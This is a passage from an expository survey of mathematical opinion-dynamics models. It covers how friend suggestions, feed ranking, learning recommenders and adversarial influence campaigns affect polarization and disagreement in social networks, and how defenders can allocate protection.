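2. About 10 per cent of the ties disappear. The chance of losing a tie is proportional to the gap between the two people's expressed opinions, which represents confirmation bias.
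3. The same number of new ties form, each between a randomly chosen person and a random friend of a friend.

Usually, a random 5 per cent of the original ties are permanent.

When confirmation bias determines which ties disappear and new ties form through friend-of-friend suggestions, the network moves from near-consensus to two opposed camps. If new ties instead connect random pairs, polarization rises only very slowly. If ties disappear at random, polarization hardly changes, even with friend-of-friend suggestions. Bhalla and colleagues had expected confirmation bias alone to be enough to polarize the network.

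A plausible explanation is that random new ties keep reconnecting the camps, while friend-of-friend ties increasingly stay within them. Once most of a person's friends are in one camp, most friends of those friends are too. The theorem about replacing ties does not prove this explanation. In their slides *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics*, Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla (2023) note that the theorem covers P + D but not P, and that random additions should also raise P + D when they replace ties between people who disagree. They list the importance of friend-of-friend suggestions as an open question.

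Dense random networks are an exception. If each person has d friends, they have roughly d² friends of friends. Once d² exceeds the number of people, almost everyone is a friend of a friend, and the suggestions are practically random. For 1,000 people this happens at about 32 ties each. The change is gradual, and polarization still rose considerably at 50 ties each, but not at 100. By the same arithmetic, people in a network of a million would need about 1,000 ties each, so the exception is unlikely to apply to large platforms.

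Permanent ties limit polarization and slow its rise. With these ties, disagreement rises along with polarization and then levels off, whereas without them it rises while the camps separate and then drops to nearly zero when the network splits.

The share of permanent ties therefore matters a great deal. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their simulated networks with the Twitter network, 25 per cent permanent ties gave the closest match to its clustering, which is how often two friends of the same person are also friends. With about 14 ties per person, each person then has roughly 1.7 permanent ties across the divide. By the two-group formula, these would hold polarization to about 5 per cent of the innate spread, so the camps would stay fairly close in the version of the model that best matches Twitter's clustering.

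### Choosing ties to reduce division

The same mathematics can guide a platform that wants to bring people together. Musco and colleagues redesign the whole network, distributing a fixed total tie weight to minimize P + D. This problem is convex, so a computer can solve it in a reasonable time. They also prove that a network with relatively few ties, in proportion to n/ε² for n people, can come within a fraction ε of the lowest possible P + D. For Twitter, they reduced a best network of 120,000 ties to 3,455 with almost no increase in P + D. The best networks did not split into two blocks and looked nearly random.

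They report that redesign lowers the index from 199.84 to 30.11 on Twitter and from 138.02 to 0.0022 on Reddit, the latter a reduction of about 60,000-fold. Twitter's starting value is impossible on their opinion scale of 0 to 1, because the index, P + D, cannot exceed the innate spread, which is at most 548/4 = 137 for 548 people. Reddit's starting value is implausible because it is just below its limit of 139, which would require nearly everyone to hold an extreme opinion and hardly influence anyone. A likely cause is that the calculation didn't subtract the average opinion. On Reddit, this omission would add about 139 to the index if the average were near 0.5. The theorems are unaffected, but the 60,000-fold figure is not good evidence of how much a redesign could achieve.

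Zhu and colleagues keep the existing network and add a limited number of ties. Their algorithm adds the tie that lowers P + D most, recalculates, and repeats. This can miss the best combination, because one tie can make another more useful. In their five-person example, a tie between two people who express the same opinion has no effect on P + D, but the same tie lowers it slightly if another tie has first moved their opinions apart.

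They guarantee that the algorithm achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible reduction. When that fraction is small, it is roughly

((1 + λ₂) / (1 + λₘₐₓ))²,

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the original network and λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue after adding every candidate tie. If these are 1 and 39, the guarantee is only a quarter of 1 per cent. In practice the algorithm does far better. On four small networks of 34 to 516 nodes, its choices of up to eight ties almost matched the best ones found by exhaustive search. A faster version chose 50 ties for a network of 1.1 million YouTube users in under two hours.

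*Towards Consensus* argues against minimizing P + D, the sum of polarization and disagreement, because polarization is summed over people and disagreement over ties, so disagreement dominates in dense networks. It minimizes P alone, which is harder because P is not convex and a new tie can increase it. For the case where the platform knows people's opinions, the paper proves bounds on the effect of adding one tie, but not of adding many.

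The paper has a stronger result for a platform that doesn't know the opinions and prepares for the worst case. For a given innate spread, the highest possible polarization P is that spread divided by (1 + λ₂)². New ties never lower λ₂, so they never raise this maximum. In the chain, introducing A to C raises λ₂ from 1 to 3, so the maximum polarization falls from a quarter of the innate spread to a sixteenth.

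The paper then compares ways of adding one tie for every two people. One strategy repeatedly connects the two people whose expressed opinions differ most. Another does not use opinions and connects people on opposite sides of the split where the network is most weakly connected, which it finds from the eigenvector for λ₂.

| Network | P at the start | Random ties | Largest opinion gap | Weakest division |
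|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.1664 | 0.1011 | 0.0221 | 0.0754 |
| Reddit | 0.0053 | 0.0035 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| US political blogs, 2004 | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 | 15.1 |
| Simulated two-group network | 3.53 | 2.58 | 1.77 | 1.81 |

The blogs are the most telling case because they were already clearly divided. The platform adds 611 ties to 16,717, an increase of less than 4 per cent, and polarization falls by 78 per cent. In the simulated network, the strategy that ignores opinions does almost as well as the one that uses them, because the network is most weakly connected along the line that divides opinion.

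These simulations assume that people accept every suggestion and that contact always draws them together. The strategy with the largest effect introduces each person to someone they strongly disagree with, so its suggestions are the least welcome. Connecting people across the weakest division is less confrontational. In the Twitter simulation, this cut polarization by more than half, while people remained about as similar to their contacts in their innate opinions as before.

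## Ranking feeds and learning from users' reactions

A ranked feed can influence people without their accepting anything, whereas a friend suggestion has no effect until someone accepts it. The feed shows people posts by accounts they don't follow, and the selection depends on what they have clicked on and watched. A record of who follows whom therefore leaves out part of the influence on a user, and that part keeps changing.

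### A feed as many weak ties

Zhou, Garimella and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, add the feed to the unit-weight form of the model as a second layer of ties. They describe the feed with two sets of shares. The share of person i's feed that is about topic k is tᵢₖ, and the share of recommended posts on topic k that person j wrote is yₖⱼ. Person j's share of i's feed is then

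fᵢⱼ = Σₖ tᵢₖ yₖⱼ.

Suppose three quarters of Ann's feed is about politics and one quarter about sport. If Ben wrote 40 per cent of the recommended posts on politics and 20 per cent of those on sport, his share of her feed is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.35. The feed adds a tie between i and j with weight

(CW / 2n)(fᵢⱼ + fⱼᵢ),

where n is the number of people, W is the sum of everyone's total tie weight, and C is the fraction by which the feed increases that sum.

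The matrix of these extra ties has low rank, meaning that a few patterns, here the topics, generate all of its rows. For 27,058 people and 100 topics, 5.4 million shares replace 732 million entries. On a network of that size, each step of the search for a better feed took 25 minutes with an exact calculation. Zhou and colleagues cut this to eight seconds by treating the feed as a correction to the follow network, which requires inverting only a 200 × 200 matrix. They computed settled opinions for 2.5 million people in about 11 minutes.

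Their data come from Twitter users who were active in American politics. One network has 1,011 people and 1,960 follow ties, and the other has 27,058 people and 268,860 ties. They estimated each user's opinion from the political accounts the user followed, and treated the estimate as the user's innate opinion. They could not see the feeds, so they used hashtags to infer each user's topics and retweets to infer who is influential on each topic. In the larger network, the feed connects about a third of all pairs of people, some 450 times as many as the follow ties do. They chose to set C to 0.1 rather than measuring it, and at that value the average feed tie is thousands of times weaker than a follow tie.

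This model cannot be used to test whether feeds divide people, because the feed only adds mutual ties, which can neither raise polarization plus disagreement (P + D) nor shift the average opinion. Since the ties are mutual, an account that appears in a million feeds is also influenced by its million readers. Zhou and colleagues justify this by arguing that people want to post what their audience likes.

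The model can, however, compare feeds. When the platform could change each topic's share of a user's feed by up to 10 percentage points, the best feed lowered P + D by 3.8 per cent in the smaller Twitter network and 6.6 per cent in the larger one. In 21 other real networks with synthetic opinions and topics, the reduction was 5.7 to 14.4 per cent. Zhou and colleagues report only the sum, so the effect on polarization alone is unknown.

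The best feeds showed users more of the highly polarizing topics and less of the uncontroversial ones, the opposite of the change that the paper's introduction gives as a useful example. Simply promoting uncontroversial topics lowered P + D by only 0.3 per cent in the two Twitter networks and not at all in the others. Promoting topics whose leading accounts disagreed with the user did almost as well as the best feed.

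Their formula for the slope of P + D explains this. Rearranged, it shows that giving a topic slightly more of someone's feed lowers P + D in proportion to the average squared distance between that person's opinion and those of the topic's authors. For a user at 0.5, a topic with authors at −0.5 is therefore four times as effective as one with authors at 0. When the platform had to leave political topics alone, the reduction in the larger network shrank from 6.6 to 2.3 per cent.

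### Reweighting the accounts people already follow

In *Rebalancing Social Feed to Minimize Polarization and Disagreement*, Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi (2023) let the platform change only how often the accounts a user already follows appear in that user's feed. Ties are one-way, and each user's total tie weight must stay the same. Cinus and colleagues set that total to 1, which gives everyone a susceptibility of 0.5.

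Suppose Ann has innate opinion 1 and follows one account that stays at 0.8 and another that stays at −0.4. With equal weights, she hears 0.2 on average and settles at 0.6. If the platform gives the second account three quarters of the weight, the average falls to −0.1 and she settles at 0.45. But if both accounts were at 0.8, she would settle at 0.9 whatever the platform did. Reweighting can therefore do little to change the opinions of users who follow only people they agree with.

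The network administrator in Chitra and Musco's model also had to keep each user's total weight fixed, but it minimized disagreement among current opinions. Cinus and colleagues instead minimize P + D at the opinions people settle on after the change. They call the change a slight nudge, but their constraints would let the platform give all of a user's attention to a single account.

With one-way ties, P + D is no longer a convex function of the weights, so a step-by-step search may miss the best solution. At each step, their algorithm calculates how P + D responds to each weight, moves the weights in the direction that lowers it, and then replaces them with the nearest weights that satisfy the constraints. Each step takes time roughly proportional to the number of ties.

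Their formula for P assumes that the average expressed opinion equals the average innate opinion, which is generally false when ties are one-way. Suppose A and B both follow C, who follows A, and their innate opinions are −0.5, −0.5 and 1. Their expressed opinions settle at 0, 0 and 0.5, so the average rises from 0 to 0.167. P is 0.167, but the formula gives 0.25 because it measures distance from the average innate opinion. The algorithm therefore also discourages changes that move the average opinion, which may be desirable but is a different aim.

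Cinus and colleagues report that the method outperformed simpler strategies on synthetic and real networks. On networks with mutual ties, it also outperformed the best possible set of equal two-way weights, because it could let one person in a pair influence the other more strongly.

### A recommender that learns from its own effects

Both of these methods assume that the platform knows people's opinions, but real recommenders have to predict what users will engage with. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that users' reactions then become new training data. If a recommendation changes someone's opinion, the next version of the recommender learns from the changed opinion.

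Machine-learning researchers call a prediction that alters what it predicts performative. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, combine this idea with the susceptibility form of the model. Each person has a second susceptibility, βᵢ, to the platform. In each round t:

1. The platform shows person i content that matches its prediction qᵢ(t) of i's opinion. This gives i a temporary base opinion, bᵢ(t) = (1 − βᵢ)sᵢ + βᵢqᵢ(t).
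2. People influence each other with these base opinions in place of their innate ones, until zᵢ(t) = (1 − aᵢ)bᵢ(t) + aᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ zⱼ(t).
3. The platform observes the result and updates its prediction. If it predicts perfectly, qᵢ(t+1) = zᵢ(t).

In a simple example, two people have innate opinions 1 and −1, listen only to each other, and have susceptibility 0.5. Their influence on each other makes each of them settle at a third of their base opinion in every round. The first prediction equals the innate opinion, so the first person's base opinion in round 1 is 1, and they settle at 0.333. With β = 0.5, their base opinion in round 2 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.667, and they settle at 0.222. The second person's opinion is always the negative of the first person's.

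| Round | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.204 | 0.073 | 0.037 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.048 | 0 |

The platform shows these two people exactly what they already think, as in Pariser's filter bubble, but they move closer together. In the standard model, each person's innate opinion pulls them back with constant force. Here the platform's prediction replaces part of that pull, and the prediction reflects an opinion that the other person has already moderated. Without influence between people, the platform would repeat their innate opinions to them, and their opinions would not change.

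Wu and colleagues prove that under perfect prediction, opinions reach a single equilibrium if the network is connected and at least one person has some stubbornness towards other people. They also prove that if everyone has the same number of ties and the same susceptibilities, a higher β brings equilibrium opinions closer together without changing their average. Full consensus requires β to approach 1, where innate opinions no longer have any influence. In their simulation of 2,163 users of the social network Pokec, opinions about smoking came close to consensus, but β averaged about 0.9. The simulation did not test whether real users are that impressionable.

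Predictions can also carry influence between people who have no tie. If the platform lacks data on someone and predicts that their opinion is the average of the opinions it can observe, the observed users influence that person even if the person ignores everyone else in the network.

A platform that learns from users' reactions also amplifies deliberate steering. Suppose three people all have innate opinion 0, susceptibility 0.5, and ties to one another. The platform keeps predicting 1 for the first person, whose β is 0.5, and the second person ignores the platform. The second person's opinion settles at 0.1 if the third also ignores the platform, but at 0.15 if the third has a β of 1, because the platform keeps repeating the third person's changed opinion back to that person.

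### Drift and clusters

Opinions behave very differently if the recommender exaggerates what people think. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with opinions from 0 to 1, in which the recommender shows only content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and only content at 0 to everyone else. Each recommendation moves the user's opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards the content shown. If that fraction is 0.2, a user at 0.6 moves to 0.68, 0.744 and 0.795 in three rounds, while one at 0.4 moves to 0.32, 0.256 and 0.205. The gap between them nearly triples, and it approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

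This example has no innate opinions. If each user's starting opinion were also their innate opinion and kept a weight of 0.1 in every round, the two users would still drift, but their stubbornness would limit them to about 0.86 and 0.14.

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, use a recommender that has to discover what holds people's attention. Opinions x and content stances c lie between −1 and 1, and a user watches a fraction w = 1/(1 + e^(−5xc)) of a video. The user's opinion then becomes

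x(t+1) = 0.9[w c + (1 − w)x(t)] + 0.1x(0).

A user with an opinion of 0.1 watches 51 per cent of a video that matches their opinion but 62 per cent of a video at 1. Users are more likely to "like" videos close to their own opinion, but learning from watch time can reward a recommender for showing more extreme ones. The video at 1 would also move the user's opinion from 0.1 to 0.60, which is a very strong influence. Davidson and Ye saw similar but weaker patterns when they lowered susceptibility from 0.9 to 0.2.

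The simulation ran for 1,000 rounds with 500 users and 21 possible stances. When most users started near neutral and the recommender strongly favoured content that had worked before, the average squared opinion rose by about 69 per cent. When users started in two camps, this average fell. One plausible reason is that users near the end of the scale have little content more extreme than their own stance and plenty that is more moderate. With somewhat weaker personalization, a single video sometimes went viral and drew almost everyone towards its stance.

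In Davidson and Ye's model, users have no ties to one another. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds these ties, as well as creators who adapt their content to their audience. If the recommender always picks creators close to a user's opinion, users form clusters around particular creators.

Their alternative takes the average opinion of everyone within d steps of the user in the network and recommends creators close to that average. In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, d = 3 greatly reduced clustering while keeping content fairly close to users' opinions. With d = 6, clustering fell further, but the content matched users' opinions much less well. Each user had about 11 direct influences, so three steps would reach nearly everyone in a randomly wired network. They reach fewer people here because users who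 agree are more likely to be connected. The best d will probably differ between networks.

Schüepp and colleagues' clustering score, like Sarle's bimodality coefficient, does not change when all the distances between opinions shrink by the same factor, so a lower score does not necessarily mean a lower P.

### Objectives that reward extreme opinions

A platform could try to prevent such outcomes by including polarization in its objective. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, show that this can fail if engagement counts for too much. A simplified version of their objective, with one user at opinion x and a recommendation with stance r, has the platform minimize

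−e x r + p x² + c r²,

where e is the reward for engagement, p the penalty for opinions far from neutral, and c the penalty for forceful recommendations. At any given moment, the best recommendation is r = ex/(2c), which makes the cost (p − e²/(4c))x².

Let p and c both be 1. If e is 1, the platform recommends content half as extreme as the user's opinion, and its cost rises as the user becomes more extreme. If e is 3, it recommends content 1.5 times as extreme, and its cost falls as the user becomes more extreme. The effect on cost reverses at e = 2, where the engagement reward exactly offsets the two penalties. Above that point, the platform gains from polarization even though its objective still includes a penalty on it.

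Mariano and Frasca derive a similar condition for many users and topics. If the weights meet it, the standard guarantees of stable control apply. Otherwise, two failures are possible but not inevitable. The best policy may let opinions grow without limit, or there may be no best policy because the platform can always get closer to the optimum without reaching it.

In their model, opinions stay bounded as long as recommendations do, so unlimited growth also requires the platform to recommend ever more extreme content, which the model allows for mathematical convenience. A real platform would run out of such content, and its users would more likely end up near the most extreme posts available, as in De Pasquale and colleagues' example.

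### Whether diversity helps

De Pasquale and colleagues counter drift by replacing some recommendations with random ones. If one recommendation in five is random, a user above 0.5 sees content that averages 0.9 instead of 1. Users who stay on their own side of the midpoint therefore end up around 0.9 or 0.1, which reduces the final gap by only a fifth. More randomness would narrow the gap further but also reduce engagement more. De Pasquale and colleagues prefer a ranking that picks items with a different viewpoint but still matches the user's other interests.

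They also warn that a varied feed may achieve little if a user's friends all agree with one another. Schüepp and colleagues designed their recommender with this objection in mind, and cite earlier work by Lin and co-authors, where standard ways of promoting diversity failed to stop polarization once creators adapted. In Wu and colleagues' model, by contrast, opinions move closer together even though the recommender shows each person only their own current opinion.

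The models also disagree about which content to add. Zhou and colleagues find that opposing topics help most and uncontroversial ones hardly at all. Davidson and Ye find that neutral content reduces polarization when only a few stances are available, and that offering a large number of stances does little to change opinions. Much of this conflict comes from how the models treat attention. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a post's pull grows with its distance from the user, but Davidson and Ye's users watch less of what they oppose. For a user at 0.5, their formula gives:

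| Stance of the content | Distance from the user | Share watched | Pull (distance × share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The content at −1 would move this user three times as far as neutral content if people gave every post equal attention, but less than half as far if they watch as Davidson and Ye assume. De Pasquale and colleagues note that people also engage with posts because the posts anger them. Neither model includes this, so the choice between opposing and neutral content depends on evidence from real feeds.

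## Outsiders who spread discord across a whole network, and how to defend it

The platforms in the last two sections changed whom people met or what they saw. An influence campaign can instead change the opinions people hold before they talk to anyone, for example with false news stories or targeted advertisements. Gaitonde and colleagues ask how much discord such a campaign can cause in a network that starts in complete agreement.

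In their model, everyone's innate opinion starts at 0. An adversary shifts these innate opinions, and people then average with their neighbours until their opinions settle, using the unit-weight form. The square root of the sum of the squared shifts cannot exceed the adversary's budget, R. With a budget of 1, the adversary can shift one person by 1, four people by 0.5 each, or 100 people by 0.1 each.

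An adversary who wants to maximize disagreement, D, faces a difficulty because the people whose differences count towards D also pull each other's opinions together.

### Patterns of opinion

The answer depends on the patterns from Bindel and colleagues' proof, which are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian L. The chain of A, B and C has three. Averaging shrinks each pattern to 1/(1 + λ) of its size, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The eigenvalue equals the pattern's disagreement divided by the sum of its squared opinions, so averaging shrinks a pattern most when neighbours differ most.

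Here each pattern is scaled to use a budget of 1:

| Pattern of A, B and C | λ | D before averaging | Remaining size of opinions | D after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, −2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/16 |

The third pattern sets B against both neighbours and starts with three times as much disagreement as the second, but it ends with less.

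In general, if the adversary spends the whole budget on one pattern, the squared opinions add up to R² before averaging and R²/(1 + λ)² afterwards. Multiplying by λ gives the disagreement:

D = λR² / (1 + λ)².

As in the 9/8 bound, the fraction λ/(1 + λ)² is at most 1/4, its value at λ = 1, so no attack on a network in consensus can create disagreement above R²/4. Mixing patterns doesn't help the adversary, because each pattern contributes to D separately and their squared sizes add up to at most R². The adversary does best by putting all of R² into the pattern with the largest λ/(1 + λ)².

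### Why the worst pattern changes

Suppose people influence each other less, and every tie in the chain has weight 1/3 instead of 1. Every eigenvalue is then a third of what it was. The pattern 1, −2, 1 now has eigenvalue 1 and produces disagreement of R²/4, while −1, 0, 1 produces only 3R²/16. The two patterns produce equal disagreement when the tie weight is about 0.58, and above that weight −1, 0, 1 produces more.

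Gaitonde and colleagues prove that this happens in every connected network. As the tie weights grow from near zero, each pattern except the flat one, in which everyone agrees, is the worst at some point. When influence is weak, averaging hardly changes opinions, so the adversary does best by setting neighbours against each other. When influence is strong, averaging quickly removes such differences, so the adversary does better by setting two large parts of the network with few ties between them against each other. Most people's neighbours then agree with them and don't pull them back.

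An adversary therefore has to know how much weight people give to their neighbours, as well as who knows whom. In the original chain, an adversary who chooses 1, −2, 1 by mistake produces a quarter less disagreement than the maximum possible. The loss can be much larger in a dense network. A pattern with eigenvalue 100 produces only about 4 per cent of the disagreement that a pattern with eigenvalue 1 would.

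### Other aims

The best attack also depends on the adversary's goal. The table shows the result of spending the whole budget on a pattern with eigenvalue λ, where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue and λₘₐₓ is the largest.

| Aim | Result | Best pattern | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, D | λR²/(1 + λ)² | Depends on the strength of ties | At most R²/4 |
| Polarization plus disagreement, P + D | R²/(1 + λ), for λ above 0 | λ₂ | R²/(1 + λ₂) |
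| Repeated disagreement, without end | R²/(2 + λ), for λ above 0 | λ₂ | R²/(2 + λ₂) |
| Total displacement from 0 | R²/(1 + λ)² | The flat pattern, λ = 0 | R² |
| Total penalty, I + 2D | R² − R²/(1 + λ)² | λₘₐₓ | R² − R²/(1 + λₘₐₓ)² |

Adding P = R²/(1 + λ)² to D = λR²/(1 + λ)² gives P + D = R²/(1 + λ). Unlike D, this sum always falls as λ rises, so the adversary chooses the smallest eigenvalue above zero.

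Repeated disagreement is the total disagreement over a series of rounds, such as election cycles, an example Gaitonde and colleagues suggest. The opinions people settle on in one round become their innate opinions for the next. With a budget of 1, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 causes disagreement of 0.25 in the first round but only 0.016 in the third. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.1 causes 0.083 in the first round and 0.056 in the third. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the totals are 0.33 and 0.48, so the second pattern causes more disagreement overall even though it causes less in the first round.

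Total displacement is the sum of the squared settled opinions. To maximize it, the adversary shifts everyone's opinion by the same amount in the same direction. Neighbours still agree with one another, so averaging doesn't undo any of the shift, and the structure of the network makes no difference.

The last row describes an adversary who wants people to be as badly off as possible. Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2021) study this aim in *Discord and Harmony in Networks*, using a game with the same two kinds of penalty as Bindel and colleagues'. They find that the adversary should set neighbours against each other. This attack also leaves the population less divided as a whole than any other attack of the same size that doesn't change the average. The same holds in the unit-weight form, where the total penalty equals the innate spread minus P. An adversary who wants to make people miserable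 would therefore choose the opposite attack from one who wants to polarize them.

### Vulnerable networks

For P + D, a single number, λ₂, measures how vulnerable a network is. In the average network with two groups, λ₂ is twice the number of cross-group ties per person:

| Cross-group ties per person | λ₂ | Maximum P + D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | R²/21 |
| 5 | 10 | R²/11 |
| 1 | 2 | R²/3 |
| 0 | 0 | R² |

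Reducing cross-group ties from five per person to one makes the worst attack almost four times as damaging. That attack gives one group a positive opinion and the other an equally negative one, which is the division Chitra and Musco assumed at the start. With innate opinions of 1 and −1 among 1,000 people, R² = 1,000, and the bound of 1,000/3 matches the sum of P (111) and D (222) in their model with one cross-group tie per person.

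A low λ₂ can come from one person on the edge of a network as well as from a split into two camps. Suppose someone in a large, dense network has a single tie of weight 1, to a contact with many other ties. If the adversary shifts only that person's innate opinion, by R, the person's expressed opinion settles near R/2 and the contact's hardly moves. P and D are then each about R²/4, so P + D is about R²/2, even if the rest of the network is closely connected. Before treating a low λ₂ as a warning of social division, a researcher should check which people the corresponding pattern sets apart.

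If the total tie weight is fixed, the maximum P + D is lowest when every pair of people has an equally strong tie. The eigenvalues add up to twice the total tie weight, so λ₂ is highest when all the eigenvalues above zero are equal. For example, spreading the chain's two units of weight equally over all three pairs raises λ₂ from 1 to 2 and lowers the maximum from R²/2 to R²/3. Real networks cannot look like this, but Gaitonde and colleagues note that sparse networks without bottlenecks, known as expanders, are also hard to divide.

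### Dividing protection among people

It is usually unrealistic to redesign a network, so Gaitonde and colleagues let a defender make some people harder to influence instead, for instance through technological literacy programmes or by reducing their exposure to misinformation. The defender gives each person i a protection wᵢ before the attack, and the adversary's limit becomes

Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ² ≤ R².

Shifting someone with protection 2 uses twice as much of the squared budget as shifting someone with protection 1 by the same amount. In the simplest version, the protections must add up to the number of people, so protecting one person more means protecting others less.

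In the chain, equal protection allows disagreement of up to R²/4. The worst attack moves A and C in opposite directions and leaves B alone, so the defender should shift some protection from B to A and C. The best division is 9/8 each for A and C and 3/4 for B, which lowers the maximum disagreement to 2R²/9. If A and C received any more, B would have so little protection that the adversary could cause more disagreement by setting B against the other two.

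The reduction is only 11 per cent, and in some networks redistributing protection achieves nothing. In a ring with equal ties, for example, everyone is in the same position, so equal protection is already the best choice.

A computer can find the best division by semidefinite programming, a standard method for problems of this kind, even though the defender has to prepare for infinitely many attacks. With R = 1, the defender can keep disagreement at or below 1 if every attack s causes disagreement of at most Σ wᵢsᵢ². For each attack, this condition is linear in the protections, so if two plans satisfy it for every attack, their average does too. The set of adequate plans is therefore convex, which lets the computer find the one with the lowest total.

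The defender then scales this plan up to use all the available protection. In the chain, the adequate plan that uses the least protection is 1/4, 1/6 and 1/4, a total of 2/3. The defender has 3 units, which is 4.5 times as much. Multiplying each protection by 4.5 gives the division above and reduces the maximum disagreement from 1 to 1/4.5, or 2/9.

The best division depends on the adversary's aim but not on R, so the defender need not know how strong the adversary is. Against an adversary who maximizes P + D, the best division is 1.25, 0.5 and 1.25, which lowers the maximum from R²/2 to 2R²/5.

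A defender can also respond after an attack starts. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (2025) studies a game in which the adversary moves first and the defender replies with counter-messages. A counter-message cancels the adversary's message when a person receives both. This approach avoids protecting people the adversary doesn't target, but the defender has to notice the attack in time.

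### Several manipulators and how to detect them

Real networks may contain several manipulators with conflicting goals. Jalan and Papachristou (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, model users who pretend to have a different innate opinion. Each user wants their final opinion to be close to both their true opinion and their neighbours' opinions, so they exaggerate to pull their neighbours' opinions towards their true one.

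Suppose two people with innate opinions 1 and −1 share a tie of weight 1. If both are honest, they settle at 1/3 and −1/3. If only the first person manipulates, their best choice is to act as if their innate opinion were 1.4, and the two settle at 0.6 and −0.2. If both manipulate, they exaggerate to 1.5 and −1.5 and settle at 0.5 and −0.5. Polarization and disagreement are then both 2.25 times as high as when both are honest, and both people are worse off by their own standards.

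In simulations on the Twitter, Reddit and political-blog networks, Jalan and Papachristou found that manipulation by the most central 1 per cent of users could change outcomes by several orders of magnitude. Adding manipulators sometimes lowered disagreement, because their effects partly offset one another. The model does not limit how far people can exaggerate, which helps explain the size of the effects.

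They also propose a test in which a platform calculates innate opinions from the settled ones and checks whether their average differs from a historical average. The test made no errors in simulations with randomly chosen manipulators. But it would not detect the discord attacks described above, because every pattern except the flat one adds up to zero and leaves the average unchanged. Nor would it detect the two people who exaggerate to 1.5 and −1.5. A test for a change in the spread of opinions would be more suitable.

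A second method for identifying the manipulators predicts each user's innate opinion from characteristics such as location or network position, then flags the users who deviate most from the prediction. The platform has to know in advance how many manipulators there are. In a network with two equal groups, the method is guaranteed to find all the manipulators only if they make up less than about 3 per cent of users.

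### Opinions formed online and disagreement offline

So far, people have disagreed with the same contacts who influence them. Gaitonde and colleagues also consider people who form their opinions online but feel disagreement with family, neighbours or colleagues offline. If L is the Laplacian of the online network and M that of the offline network, the disagreement is

s′(I + L)⁻¹ M (I + L)⁻¹ s.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have an offline tie of weight 1 to both Cara and Dan, and there are no other offline ties. The adversary can set Ann against Ben, or Ann and Ben against Cara and Dan. The table shows the offline disagreement when R = 1 for four online networks. In each network, every person's ties have a total weight of 2.

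| Online network | Ann against Ben | Ann and Ben against Cara and Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Same as offline | 0.222 | 0.160 |
| Offline ties at 0.89, plus Ann–Ben and Cara–Dan at 0.22 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| All six ties at 0.67 | 0.149 | 0.298 |
| Only Ann–Ben and Cara–Dan, at 2 | 0.080 | 4.000 |

In the last network, the members of each pair talk only to each other online, so nothing moderates the difference between the pairs. Offline, they talk only to the other pair. The worst attack causes 18 times as much disagreement as it does when the online and offline networks are the same.

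The second row shows that the adversary is not always weakest when the networks match. A little online contact between Ann and Ben weakens the attack that does the most damage when the networks match, and the adversary gains less from the alternative. Gaitonde and colleagues found this case numerically and regard it as unusual. They prove that the adversary gains a lot if the population can be split into two groups with many ties between them offline but very few online. The adversary gains little if the total weight of ties between the two groups is similar in both networks for every possible split, even if the individual ties differ.

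This version of the model assumes that offline contacts have no influence on opinions. *Coordination Games on Multiplex Networks* (2026) instead lets the same people influence each other through two networks, either at the same time or by switching between them. When both networks act at the same time, the update rule uses their weighted sum. For the last row of the table, giving the offline network a weight of one tenth lowers the worst disagreement from 4 to about 2, and equal weights lower it to 0.44. The most extreme results are unlikely to apply, because people who argue with their relatives are usually influenced by them a little.

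### Initial consensus, knowledge and the budget

Starting from consensus simplifies the mathematics but understates what a small campaign can do in a society that is already divided. Suppose the innate opinions in the chain are already proportional to −1, 0, 1 and scaled so that their squares add up to 1, which makes disagreement 0.25. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 who pushes A and C further apart raises disagreement by 0.0525, 21 times the 0.0025 that the same budget creates from consensus. The bound of R²/4 therefore doesn't limit the disagreement an adversary can add to an existing division. From any starting point, however, the square root of D cannot rise by more than R/2.

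Galeotti and colleagues show that an adversary who wants people to be badly off does best by amplifying existing divisions, especially those that set neighbours against each other. With a small budget, worsening an existing disagreement can therefore be more effective than starting a new one.

An adversary may not need to know users' opinions to spread discord. When everyone agrees at the start, it only has to learn who is connected and how strongly. *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* tests attackers who can radicalize a fixed share of users when opinions differ. Attackers who knew both the network and everyone's opinions raised disagreement by at most about 1.4 times as much as those who knew only the network. Knowing the opinions tended to help more when they varied more widely. Keeping opinions private is therefore a weak defence if the network is public.

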